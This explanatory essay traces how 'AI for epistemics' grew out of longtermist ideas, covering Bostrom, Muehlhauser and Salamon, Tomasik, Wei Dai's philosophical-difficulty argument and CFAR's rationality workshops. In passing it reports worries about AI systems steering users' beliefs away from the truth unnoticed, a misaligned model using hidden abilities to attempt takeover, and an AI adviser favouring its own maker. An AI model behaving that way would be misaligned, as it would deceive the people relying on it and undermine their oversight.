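# How AI for Epistemics Became a Safety Proposal: From Differential Intellectual Progress to AI Tools for Existential Security

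## What the proposal is and the ideas it rests on

AI for epistemics is the proposal to build artificial intelligence that helps people find out what is true and decide well. Epistemics here means how people and institutions form beliefs, and how reliably they arrive at the truth. The proposal covers getting AI systems to give answers that tend to lead people towards the truth, and building tools that improve their users' beliefs and decisions, such as fact-checkers, forecasting systems and aids to moral reasoning. Supporters want these improvements soon because they think very powerful AI will force governments and companies into decisions that could end in human extinction, and that good tools would make the wrong decisions less likely.

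*Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle a rapid transition to advanced AI, includes a tool called "ambient superforecasting". A person types in a question about the future, as they would into a search engine, and gets back a probability as good as a superforecaster's (someone with an exceptional forecasting record). Suppose a government uses such a tool to help decide whether to sign a treaty with a rival that limits the training of the most powerful AI systems. Officials ask how likely the rival is to cheat undetected within three years, then ask again assuming the treaty allows inspections. If the answers are 40 per cent and 10 per cent, the officials know to push for an inspection clause.

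The treaty and the numbers are invented, but Lukas Finnveden raised a similar question in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), asking what would happen if the United States made a particular deal with China on how to handle the most powerful AI. He thought it especially important to learn whether AI leads people towards the truth on such political questions, which draw on many disciplines. A three-year forecast is also hard to trust. Finnveden expects that developers will have no outcomes to train on for forecasts beyond about a year, and will have to work out from shorter forecasts which kinds of reasoning are reliable.

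Forethought's view of the main difficulty has since changed. *AI for AI for Epistemics* starts from the claim that existing models could already support many useful tools that nobody has put in the effort to build. As AI takes over more research and software development, Forethought expects that anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong versions quickly. It would still be hard to get people to trust the right tools, and to check that the tools are accurate where no independent standard of correctness exists. A powerful tool could steer its users' beliefs away from the truth without anyone noticing, which Forethought calls epistemic misalignment. A mediocre tool could also win trust early and keep it simply because people are used to it (trust lock-in). Forethought's current advice therefore includes collecting examples of good judgement for later training and making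 tools that outsiders can audit.

### The ideas behind it

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet, so longtermists give great weight to anything that could prevent or ruin those lives. This explains why many of these writers consider extinction so much worse than disasters that humanity would survive. People who aren't longtermists can also object to extinction, since it would kill everyone alive today.

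The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that distinction its standard form. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible, but it would not count, because the loss must be permanent and humanity could recover. A permanent halt to technological development would count, even if nobody died of it. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* specifies that the potential is for "desirable" future development, so a future with advanced technology but nothing worth having could also count.

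Bostrom also pointed out that trial and error is useless against such risks. People learned to live with fires, epidemics and bad medicines largely by suffering them and adjusting, but no one would be left to adjust after an extinction. People have to rely on foresight instead, which is a large part of why those who worry about existential risk came to care about forecasting and reasoning.

Existential security is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Keeping it low enough is demanding, because even a constant risk of one in a thousand per year would leave humanity only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years (0.999^1000). A society that got past one dangerous technology would still have to keep noticing new dangers and dealing with them. This is a reason to improve epistemics that does not depend on any single threat.

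Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by automating almost all economically relevant tasks. It could arrive very quickly if there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that a century of progress might happen in a decade, leaving officials months to make decisions that once took years. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas inform much of this literature, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that having two years rather than two months for some of the safety work could make an enormous difference.

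Differential technological development means changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The term comes from the same 2002 paper. Bostrom reasoned that bans on commercially valuable technologies leak, and that with something like a self-replicating machine one leak could be fatal. What people can affect is the speed of different lines of work, and perhaps their sequence: vaccines and sensors ahead of engineered pathogens, say. He wanted to slow the dangerous technologies as well as speed up the protective ones. Among the technologies worth promoting he listed intelligence augmentation and information technology, because they "can make us smarter individually and collectively". The seed of AI for epistemics is in that sentence. (Later writers extended the idea from technologies to knowledge, under the name differential intellectual progress.)

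He put superintelligence on the same list. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help with the other risks, partly by advising on policy. Supporters of AI for epistemics also want good advice from AI, but they want it before superintelligence, so that people can use it in deciding how, or how fast, to build one. Elicit's blog post *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* describes the aim as making the ability to understand and steer the world grow faster than the ability to disrupt it.

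### The shared argument

Put together from several authors, the case runs like this:

1. Many catastrophes would come from mistakes rather than malice.
2. Better-informed decision-makers make fewer mistakes.
3. AI can supply better information.
4. People can influence when such tools arrive, and so can try to have them in use before the most dangerous decisions.

Finnveden makes the boldest version of the claim about mistakes. His *Project ideas*, a list from January 2024, attributes most existential risk from misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) to future people underestimating a danger that turned out to be real. Writing for Forethought later that year, he described most of the risk of AI takeover, and most of the risk of extinction, as "unforced errors". He said his probability of takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold well-calibrated beliefs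 about it. That is a subjective estimate, with no past takeovers to check it against. 80,000 Hours also presents its view that genuinely malicious actors are uncommon as a guess.

Bostrom's 2002 paper partly conflicts with this claim. His rough ranking of the sudden ways intelligent life could end puts deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, though he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Finnveden, however, strongly suspects that the powerful people who don't want extinction could stop the few who do. By this reasoning, a terrorist attack is also a mistake by the governments that failed to prevent it. That makes the claim easier to defend but less informative, because almost any avoidable disaster would count as someone's mistake.

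Another kind of disaster fits neither label. Rivals may all see a danger clearly and still race towards it because none trusts the others to stop. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who traces many wars to trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. A good forecaster might help with information but does much less to make commitments reliable, which is presumably why Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) pairs epistemic tools with tools for negotiation and for verifying treaties.

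In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman uses the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate how AI advisers could improve decisions. Much of the relevant knowledge already existed before the pandemic. Specialists knew about the 1918 influenza and had named coronaviruses as a likely source of the next pandemic. Shulman hopes AI advisers would help in large part by changing who gets blamed. A local official in Wuhan who might have played down the outbreak to protect his career could instead follow an adviser known to be honest, and point to the advice if his superiors complained. A government that underspent on vaccines would look worse to voters if everyone could see that the same adviser had recommended spending more.

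This only works if people on all sides trust the adviser. Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a harder problem: politics is partly a contest for power, and a party out of office could ask its own advisers how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Better information helps people reach whatever goals they have. 80,000 Hours accepts that the tools could even help someone seize power, and recommends distributing them widely. Human forecasting is also a discouraging precedent. Finnveden concedes that it has never "taken off", though he expects AI forecasting to catch on more easily, partly because the AI field already scores its systems numerically.

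The claim that AI can supply better information has the most direct support of the four, at least for questions with checkable answers. Cheap machine labour allows much more thorough investigation than people can afford today. Developers can also control what an AI system has seen, as Finnveden observed. They can train it on text up to a certain date, ask it about later events, and compare methods by score. Nobody can do this cleanly with people, because they read the news. The method doesn't work well where answers are contested or arrive decades later, as in much of philosophy and long-range strategy. Conflicts of interest are another difficulty. In Shulman's example, a regulator asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and receives a proposal very favourable to OpenAI. Even if the proposal were right, the regulator would have little reason to believe it.

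The obvious objection to speeding up these tools is that companies will build the profitable ones without encouragement. Forethought largely agrees about the most commercially attractive tools and finds it hard to imagine bringing any key application forward by decades. It estimates a gain of a few weeks or months in some cases, and perhaps years for tools that the market neglects. Small gains could still matter during rapid progress if they put a protective capability ahead of the danger it addresses. 80,000 Hours offers mRNA vaccines as evidence that useful technologies can arrive later than they need to. Researchers had proven the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. However, the lag closed within a year once money and urgency appeared, which is roughly what someone content to wait for the market would predict. 80,000 Hours replies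 that with advanced AI the urgency may come too late.

Building these tools might also speed up the dangers, since a system that forecasts well may also plan well. 80,000 Hours considers this effect small compared with that of the billions already going into general AI, and advises choosing safer projects such as fact-checking. Supporters have a practical advantage over people who want to slow AI down, because a small team can build a tool without anyone's agreement, while delaying a technology usually takes consensus. This probably helps explain why recent proposals rely so heavily on the accelerating half of Bostrom's idea.

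### The communities involved

Four overlapping groups developed these ideas. The rationalists are a community that formed around blogs such as LessWrong in the late 2000s, with a shared interest in reasoning well and an early worry about AI. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to do as much good as possible, and many of them came to treat existential risk as a priority. The two groups share members, forums and funders, and both Forethought and 80,000 Hours belong to their world. *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, a post on an archive of effective altruist writing, lists Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, as part of Forethought's team. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its profile draws extensively on Forethought's 2025 paper, so agreement between them should not count as two independent judgements. The Ethereum community, formed around the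 blockchain platform of that name, entered the discussion largely through the platform's co-founder Vitalik Buterin and his programme of defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. Digital democrats build online tools for public deliberation, most famously in Taiwan. They started from the question of how citizens who disagree can govern together, which had little to do with extinction. Some of their tools may resemble those on a Forethought list, but that alone is weak evidence that either group got the idea from the other.

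The ten cases run from the early 2010s to 2026, with dates marking when each idea or project took recognisable form:

| Date | Case |
|---|---|
| Early 2010s | Differential intellectual progress and philosophical competence |
| From 2012 | Rationality training at the Center for Applied Rationality |
| From the mid-2010s | Digital democracy and collective-intelligence projects |
| 2017 | Improving institutional decision-making as a cause |
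| 2021 | Truthful AI as a public standard |
| 2023 | Information defense in defensive accelerationism |
| 2024 | The naming of the field |
| From 2024 | From truthful AI to wise AI |
| 2024–2026 | Funders, fellowships and competitions |
| 2025–2026 | AI tools for existential security |

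## Differential intellectual progress and philosophical competence

In 2012, in a book chapter called "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended Bostrom's idea about the order of technologies to knowledge in general, and called the result differential intellectual progress. Both worked at the institute soon renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of worry about AI. Muehlhauser announced the chapter in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* as a draft under peer review for a Springer volume, and he had a preprint online by the end of March 2012.

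In his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser defined differential intellectual progress as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, this means work on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of safety should outpace work on making AI more capable.

The word "philosophical" shows how much wider this is than the older idea. Most of Bostrom's 2002 examples were things that somebody could build. A better account of what people should want from a superintelligence isn't a device, but it may matter a great deal whether it arrives before the superintelligence does. The new term also allows a comparison between technology as a whole and the wisdom to use it, where the old one compared technologies with each other. (Bostrom later stretched "technology" to cover methods and institutional designs, so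 the two terms now nearly coincide.)

Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition gives researchers a good question to ask about a project, but it doesn't help them decide whether the project would reduce risk or increase it. For example, a discovery about how an AI system represents its goals could help people both control the system and make it more powerful.

### Wisdom as a shared interest

Brian Tomasik took up the idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). Tomasik mainly wants to reduce suffering, including any suffering in the computations a future AI might run, and he would replace "risk" with "suffering" in Muehlhauser's definition. He disagrees with many other longtermists about what the future should contain and doubts, for instance, that spreading life through space would be good, so he looked for something that people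 with conflicting values could all support.

Tomasik proposed working toward a more reflective world. In a race to build AI, each team feels pressure to build whatever will win, even if it is much worse than what the team would ideally want and ignores what everyone else wants. If the race slows, the teams have time to find a compromise that each prefers to gambling on winning the race. Tomasik asks readers to imagine people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they were about to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but he doubts they could have matched the centuries of extra wisdom that the real world gained by waiting.

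Most people would agree that a richer society has more room for reflection, but Tomasik thought the relevant question was whether the world gains more wisdom per unit of economic output when growth is slow. He suggested that it might, but only by analogy with crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly. But he acknowledged that growth may encourage trade and prevent wars, and that a cold war could slow the economy while speeding up the military research he feared. He concluded that the effect of faster growth was unclear.

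Tomasik also found two limits to the claim that everyone gains from wisdom. If only the cautious slow down to think, the reckless win the race. Wisdom also serves goals that others oppose. His example is disaster shelters, which could let civilisation recover from a near-extinction. Most altruists like them, but he probably opposes them because they make it more likely that humanity will colonise space without making its values more humane. If ten people work for shelters and one works against, the net effort is nine. If education multiplies both groups by a hundred, the net effort becomes 900, and the opponent is much worse off even though the ratio of supporters to opponents is the same.

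Tomasik hoped such cases were rare, but they may be more common in politics. The same reasoning applies to a forecasting tool that everyone can use. The positive-sum argument works best where people share a fear, such as losing control of AI, and disagree mainly about the facts.

### Cognitive enhancement

Making people smarter, for example through drugs or genetic selection, is a hard case for differential intellectual progress because it speeds up both kinds of research. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom noted that smarter people might solve the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligence to its makers' intentions, but would probably also build the superintelligence sooner. He observed that if enhancement accelerated everything by the same factor, history would follow the same course, only earlier. What matters, then, is which kind of research enhancement would speed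 up more.

He saw reasons to expect work on the control problem to benefit more. AI developers can make a lot of progress by trial and error, but nobody can practise controlling a superintelligence before one exists. Work on control therefore depends more on foresight, and he expected extra intelligence to help more with foresight than with trial and error. Smarter people might also recognise the problem sooner.

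Bostrom also considered how an earlier arrival of superintelligence would affect the total risk. Some dangers, such as asteroid strikes, add up for as long as humanity is exposed to them, and a superintelligence that arrived sooner could end that exposure sooner. The risk of building the first superintelligence comes from a single step and depends on how well people have prepared for it, so an earlier date could increase this risk if less preparation had been done by then. Bostrom leaned towards enhancement because he expected smarter people to be better prepared even if they had fewer years.

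The same kind of reasoning led him to the opposite conclusion about computer hardware. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, faster hardware may bring general AI sooner without adding much wisdom. It may also favour brute-force designs that people understand less well, and allow more groups to compete to build general AI.

The case for enhancement is plausible but rests on a guess about what safety research is like. Much of that research now consists of experiments on real language models, so trial and error helps it more than Bostrom's picture suggests, though nobody has a superintelligence to practise on. AI research tools raise the same worry as smarter researchers. Finnveden later drew a useful distinction between making a model more capable and getting better at drawing out abilities it already has, and he much prefers the second. A misaligned model could use its hidden abilities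 to try to take over, whereas people who learn to draw them out find out what the model can do and can use it for safety work.

### Wei Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, had a more specific worry about wisdom falling behind. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, noted that he had been pressing it "since the early days", apparently without much success. He filled in the reasoning in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which he posted the same day. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

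1. A good long-term future depends on right answers to philosophical questions that people find very hard.
2. Powerful AI will bring decisions that turn on these questions before people have answered them.
3. People do sometimes make philosophical progress, but nobody understands how.
4. Without that understanding, developers may be unable to build an AI that does philosophy well, or to tell whether they have built one.
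5. So a civilisation with powerful AI may act on wrong answers, with permanent results.

The treatment of digital minds is an example of the kind of decision Dai has in mind. Forethought, citing his concern, imagines humanity handing over the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or failing to give moral consideration to digital minds that deserve it. Knowing which mistake is looming requires a correct view of what consciousness is and why it matters, which an engineer can't get by running the system for longer.

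A commenter, William_S, suggested that people might need to get far fewer of these philosophical questions right to reach a pretty good future than to reach the best possible one. Dai agreed that humanity might get lucky, but thought it unwise to rely on luck when trying to minimise existential risk. They disagreed partly about what counts as a catastrophe. William_S had in mind descendants of humanity living happy lives while missing out on something vastly better. On Bostrom's definition, that could be an existential catastrophe if the loss were permanent and large enough. Someone who finds that definition too broad will find Dai's first premise less alarming.

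The third premise rests on Dai's account of philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. He wrote in 2019 that machine-learning systems extrapolate more or less at random on inputs unlike their training data, whereas people can sometimes notice that a case is strange, feel confused and start to reason about it. His examples include whether moral concern should extend to insects or to learning algorithms. He suspects this kind of reasoning can solve almost any problem, but extremely slowly.

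He compared it to a theoretical computer described by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, which can revise its output any number of times. The machine counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last output is correct. An observer can't tell whether the current output is the last. In mathematics a proof can settle a dispute, but in philosophy there may always be another counterargument to come.

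Developers might try to copy the process by training an AI on human philosophy. Dai divides the process into three parts: people propose arguments, they evaluate them, and past arguments change how they propose and evaluate later ones. Evaluation looks the easiest to learn, because developers could train a model on human verdicts and then have a computer search for the arguments that score highest. But people's standards would have kept changing, and that change happens inside their heads, so a model has little data to learn it from. Examples of people having important new ideas are also scarce. A system that had learned only to evaluate might do well for years and then settle on answers that people would eventually have rejected. Nobody could catch the error by comparing its answers with human ones, because people wouldn't have reached their own answers yet.

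A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed a practical way around this, which was to build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and start to trust them once they consistently agreed with one another and with groups of people reasoning under protected conditions. Dai answered that the models could all fail on a class of problems that nobody had noticed yet and so nobody would think to test.

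Philosophy may also have no right answers, in which case an AI can't miss them and the word "wrong" in Dai's conclusion loses much of its meaning. Even then, people would have to choose which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing important decisions to machines, and they could regret their choice.

Dai originally saw three ways for AI to turn out well. People could solve the important problems themselves and program the answers into AI. They could solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how to solve them reliably, and program in the method. Or an AI could learn philosophical reasoning from people or from simulations of them. He later added two more, suggested by other writers, which made him slightly more optimistic. Humanity could halt technological progress after developing AI but before colonising space, and spend thousands or millions of years thinking.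 Or AI systems could stay under their users' control and keep them safe until enough of them had worked out the answers.

He thought something would probably go wrong along any of these routes because of competition and coordination failures. Another commenter, Shmi, complained that lists like this tend to reflect a lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had never claimed the list was complete, and that people's repeated failure to find an easy approach is some evidence that the problem is hard. That seems fair, though the evidence is weak because so few people have tried.

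### Could an aligned AI help later?

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, thought humanity could leave much of this philosophical work until later. He thought that if developers built corrigible AI, which accepts correction and defers to the people in charge, and enough of those people cared about philosophy, they could use the AI to help with the hard questions. In the post's comments, he told Dai that he was most optimistic about this approach and expected it to "just work".

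Dai doubted that people's values would survive the wait. Because AI companies compete for customers, he expected their systems to give users what they asked for, and some users would ask for risky things. If the systems answered to the companies instead, the companies would hold enough power to corrupt whoever ran them. Even a careful AI would have to ask people about whatever it was unsure of, and in a fast-changing world its questions could distort those people's values.

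Shah replied that people could also run into corrupting questions without AI. He suggested that the AI could hold back the dangerous ones while helping its users work out a theory of which questions do harm. But that theory would itself be philosophy, and Dai expected AI to help little with metaphilosophy unless people had already made progress on it. Shah saw no argument for Dai's expectation. He said that whether a corrigible AI could help with hard philosophy was a crux for him.

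They then argued about whether AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophy. Dai expected it to, because experiments expose errors in technical work, so developers can push machine learning much harder there without it going off course, and because companies will pay more for technical ability. Shah pointed out that plenty of philosophical writing is freely available online. He expected AI to develop roughly as humans did and to end up with a similar mix of abilities. He added that there might be more room for improvement in philosophy, since humans are only just capable of it, though he called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong.

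Neither persuaded the other, but both conceded points. Dai accepted that AI might acquire philosophical ability as humans did, for reasons nobody understands. He thought it risky to count on this, and asked how anyone would know whether an AI that seemed to help was leading people astray. Shah called the point about risk a strong argument for Dai's position. He also admitted he had no good arguments for his own optimism, and removed it from the newsletter.

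Developments since 2019 lend some support to both Dai and Shah. Forethought attributes the strength of AI coding agents partly to how easy it is to check whether code works, as Dai would have predicted. Language models have also learned to write fluent philosophy, much as Shah's point about online text suggested. But their fluency doesn't settle Dai's question, because bad arguments can also be fluent and persuasive.

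Shah's reply succeeds against the claim that people must finish philosophy before they build powerful AI, but it doesn't show that they can leave all of it until afterwards. Finnveden considers the argument that AI can help with such problems later, and calls it one of the best reasons not to work on them now. But he worries that the AI that can analyse a problem may arrive after the AI that causes it. Bad conclusions may also be hard to undo. He thinks people who had reasoned their way into a bad position on ethics might no longer share his view of which ways of reasoning to trust. On this view, planning to rely on AI's help later is a reason to build AI for epistemics early, so that the help arrives in time.

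Dai has since become more doubtful. Apart from a lasting pause in AI development, his main hope had been for AI that is both aligned with humans and very good at philosophy. In a later post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he suggests that these two aims may conflict. A good alignment researcher needs to understand what values are, but philosophers haven't settled this, so the researcher should for now be confused or uncertain about it. Presumably an AI with that attitude would also be unsure what being aligned requires of it. Dai wrote that he had recently realised the possible conflict and didn't know how far to change his mind.

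### What reached the later proposals

Dai's influence on AI for epistemics is the easiest to document. In his list of project ideas, Finnveden refers readers to Dai's writing on metaphilosophy for notes on how AI might or might not help with philosophical progress. Forethought named Dai in 2026 when it described epistemic misalignment. It has also interviewed him for *Could AI help solve philosophy*, which discusses whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future.

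The link from Muehlhauser and Salamon is looser. Tomasik cites them by name. The *Differential progress* topic page on the EA Forum, effective altruists' main discussion site, lists Finnveden's 2024 article on AI for epistemics and the results of that year's essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. So somebody on the forum saw these as versions of the same idea, but the label doesn't establish that the writers had read the 2012 chapter. Finnveden puts such projects under "differential technology development", which is closer to Bostrom's term.

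Carl Shulman is a more personal link between the Center on Long-Term Risk essay and Finnveden's list. The essay quotes his suggestions for improving how institutions judge AI and other developments, such as forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and "science courts". Finnveden thanked him in 2024 for many of the ideas in the list. Tomasik was less enthusiastic in 2013. He put two question marks after the heading for Shulman's suggestions, and worried that they would speed up technology and perhaps arms races if militaries used them.

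Those suggestions were the most practical in these early texts, and they relied on human forecasters and new institutions. None of the writers described an AI tool that a small team could build. Muehlhauser and Salamon set priorities for research. Tomasik recommended liberal-arts education and TED talks, and thought people should probably "Like" thoughtful material on Facebook. Dai wanted a theory of philosophy or, failing that, an AI design that could undo damage to its users' values. A commenter on his post did mention computer models that had sharpened philosophical debates, such as the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments between strategies for cooperation. Another replied that the models had only made existing points visible to more people.

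By 2024, language models had made such tools plausible, so Finnveden could be much more concrete. He suggested AI that imitates people of different ideologies well enough for a user to test arguments on it, and AI that searches a person's stated views for contradictions or uneven standards of evidence. Neither tool depends on having the right answer to a philosophical question, which avoids part of Dai's problem, but a user whose views are consistent could still be wrong about which minds matter morally.

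## Rationality training at the Center for Applied Rationality

Tomasik and Dai wanted humanity to become wiser before it built powerful AI. Anna Salamon, who co-wrote the chapter on differential intellectual progress, tried to build a course for this purpose. From 2012 she worked on the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs residential workshops on reasoning and decision-making. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) recalls that she began at the suggestion of MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays supplied much of the classic workshop material.

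When Salamon started working on AI risk in 2008, she estimated that the field had perhaps five full-time workers. She wanted CFAR to give such people a community where they felt less isolated, and CFAR also found new people to do the work. Most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and other safety projects or because they expected it to help in some other way.

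Julia Galef and Michael "Valentine" Smith had joined CFAR in 2012 to create a "cause-neutral" organisation, one that would teach good thinking without favouring any particular way of improving the world, rather than one focused on AI safety. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon (2016) admitted that she had handled this badly, which she blamed on poor planning rather than deviousness.

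### Inside a workshop

A typical workshop lasts four and a half days, with about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers. Guests take small classes and spend much of the remaining time applying the techniques to problems in their own lives. One habit is to set a five-minute timer after noticing an important problem and try to solve it before time runs out.

Double crux is a method for two people who disagree. Suppose Ann and Ben work at an AI safety group and can't agree on whether to publish a new training method. Each looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about publishing if it turned out to be false. Ann opposes publishing because she thinks AI companies don't have the method yet, while Ben favours it because he thinks they do. This is a double crux because the same fact would change one of their minds, whichever way it turned out. They can now stop arguing about publication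 and find out whether the companies have the method. If they still disagree about that, they repeat the process on that question. The method is less useful when the disagreement comes from different values, or when nobody can check the crux.

A premortem is a way to find weaknesses in a plan. Someone planning to change careers, for example, imagines that a year has passed and the plan has failed, then asks what went wrong. They might decide that their savings ran out. They change the plan to fix that weakness, imagine failure again, and repeat this until failure would be a real surprise. People tend to defend a plan when asked whether it might fail, and may find it easier to think of causes if they assume it has already failed.

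### Did the workshops change people?

*2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) compared surveys that participants completed shortly before a workshop with surveys they completed about a year later. Of 196 people who completed the first survey for workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, 135 completed the second. Their average age was about 27.

Thirteen of the 24 measures showed a statistically significant improvement, far more than chance would likely produce. The effect size, d, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the first survey's scores. A d of 0.3 would take someone from the middle of the original group to about the 62nd percentile.

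| Measure | Effect size (d) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Belief in one's ability to meet challenges | 0.16 | Yes |
| Logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
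| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations about one's own thinking and plans | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | -0.10 | No |

These are modest gains, mostly in how people felt and worked. The study has very little evidence on whether they reasoned better, which matters more to anyone hoping that training would improve decisions about AI. Keys explicitly left participants' epistemics outside the study's focus. The survey tested for four reasoning errors, but the sample showed no significant sign of three of them even before the workshop, so there was no detectable error to reduce. The fourth test was a puzzle in which a married man, Jack, looks at Anne, and Anne looks at an unmarried man, George. Participants had to say whether a married person was looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but it's easy to think that nobody can tell without knowing her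 marital status. Before the workshop, 34 per cent answered correctly, and afterwards 43 per cent of a different set of participants did, a difference that chance could easily explain.

CFAR's small randomised trial in 2012 had found gains in emotional stability and in people's belief that they could meet challenges. CFAR chose not to use a control group this time because that would have meant finding people who wanted to come and keeping them away for a year. Without one, Keys had to argue indirectly that the participants wouldn't have improved anyway. Happiness and emotional stability don't usually rise during people's twenties, and conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year. The time between surveys also varied from about six to eighteen months. If participants had been steadily maturing, those who waited longer should have improved more, but they didn't.

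That last check doesn't rule out a quick recovery from a low point. If people sign up when their lives feel stuck, many will feel better six months later whatever they do. Keys replied that many participants book months ahead, which gives them time to recover before the first survey. He also asked the staff whether people tend to arrive at a high or a low point. Five replied, and their average was 0.4 on a scale from -10 to 10, slightly towards a high point. I would not put much weight on five guesses, and the staff who replied all stressed their uncertainty.

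Keys dealt more convincingly with the people who never returned the second survey. Even if none of them had changed, the average effects would still be 69 per cent as large. Self-report is a bigger problem, because the workshop taught people that they should plan for obstacles and use their emotions, which gave them more reason to say afterwards that they did. Keys advised giving less weight to these answers, which belong to the two measures with the largest effects.

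The study gives decent evidence that participants who replied felt their lives had improved, and weaker evidence that the workshop was responsible. It can't separate the effects of the techniques from those of everything else at the workshop. Keys counted new friendships and a changed self-image among the workshop's effects, which is reasonable for deciding whether to attend but doesn't show whether double crux or a premortem works. A CFAR researcher posting as "Dan from CFAR" described the standard psychological scales as mainly a "sanity check" on whether the workshop was doing something.

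### The turn to AI safety

A year after the study, CFAR made its interest in AI explicit. Salamon (2016), in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, argued that efforts to make AI safe were "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" than by a shortage of supporters. In Salamon's view, persuading more people to repeat MIRI's views would achieve little, because making AI safe was a research problem and "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." CFAR would instead teach general thinking skills to the fairly small groups likely to matter, such as machine-learning researchers who cared about the problem and effective altruists choosing careers.

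Salamon called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures how accurate someone's probability forecasts are. A commenter, Jonah Sinick, pointed out that lower Brier scores are better, so the aim should be to reduce them. CFAR would continue its public workshops, partly because it needed the revenue.

Many readers liked the new focus, but others thought it would undermine the thinking CFAR wanted to improve. One commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* agreed that AI safety was important but feared that participants would feel more pressure to accept the community's view of it rather than form their own. Another, who was very sceptical of MIRI's work on AI, had been willing to attend a workshop partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI.

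The most detailed criticism came from a lawyer who had attended one of the first training camps in 2011 and commented on Salamon's follow-up post. The lawyer argued that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI would be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that led to worrying about AI. Even honest staff would miss what other kinds of people could teach them. The lawyer also argued that progress was unusually hard to check, because few people can tell whether AI risk has gone down, whereas anyone can look up the global temperature. CFAR was also proposing to train the experts who might otherwise notice that it was failing. The lawyer thought CFAR could offer seminars for AI researchers but should not make them its whole mission.

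In a follow-up post, Salamon promised that CFAR would give students the information they would want, even where staff thought it misleading, and introduce them to skilled thinkers whatever their views. She wrote that CFAR should do nothing to students that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". This is a good rule against manipulation, but it does less about the lawyer's worry, because teachers can be completely open about their methods and still have a skewed set of them. Salamon responded to the suggestion of two separate organisations by saying that there probably wasn't enough money or staff for a good independent one. She mentioned, however, that Galef was starting a small project under CFAR's auspices, without a position on AI, to help people hold double-crux conversations.

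She seems to have found the position hard to express. In a comment that month on Zolayvar (2016), *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, she wrote that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and asked for help saying it more clearly.

Another commenter on the follow-up post doubted that AI safety lacked general thinking skills, and suggested bringing in philosophers if researchers were weak on the philosophical side of the problem. A defender of training answered with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped identify the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. He and his colleagues expected to finish a textbook on decision-making in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished,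 and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The story shows that expertise doesn't guarantee good judgement. But as someone replied, it is also awkward for teachers of rationality, since knowing about the error had not protected Kahneman from it.

The best evidence that CFAR affected AI safety is more about the connections people made than about their reasoning. A supporter credited CFAR with inspiring many of the volunteers behind a Future of Life Institute conference that brought Elon Musk together with leading AI researchers. Musk afterward pledged $10 million to AI safety. That may have been valuable, but one would expect it from a good recruiting network even if nobody's forecasts had improved.

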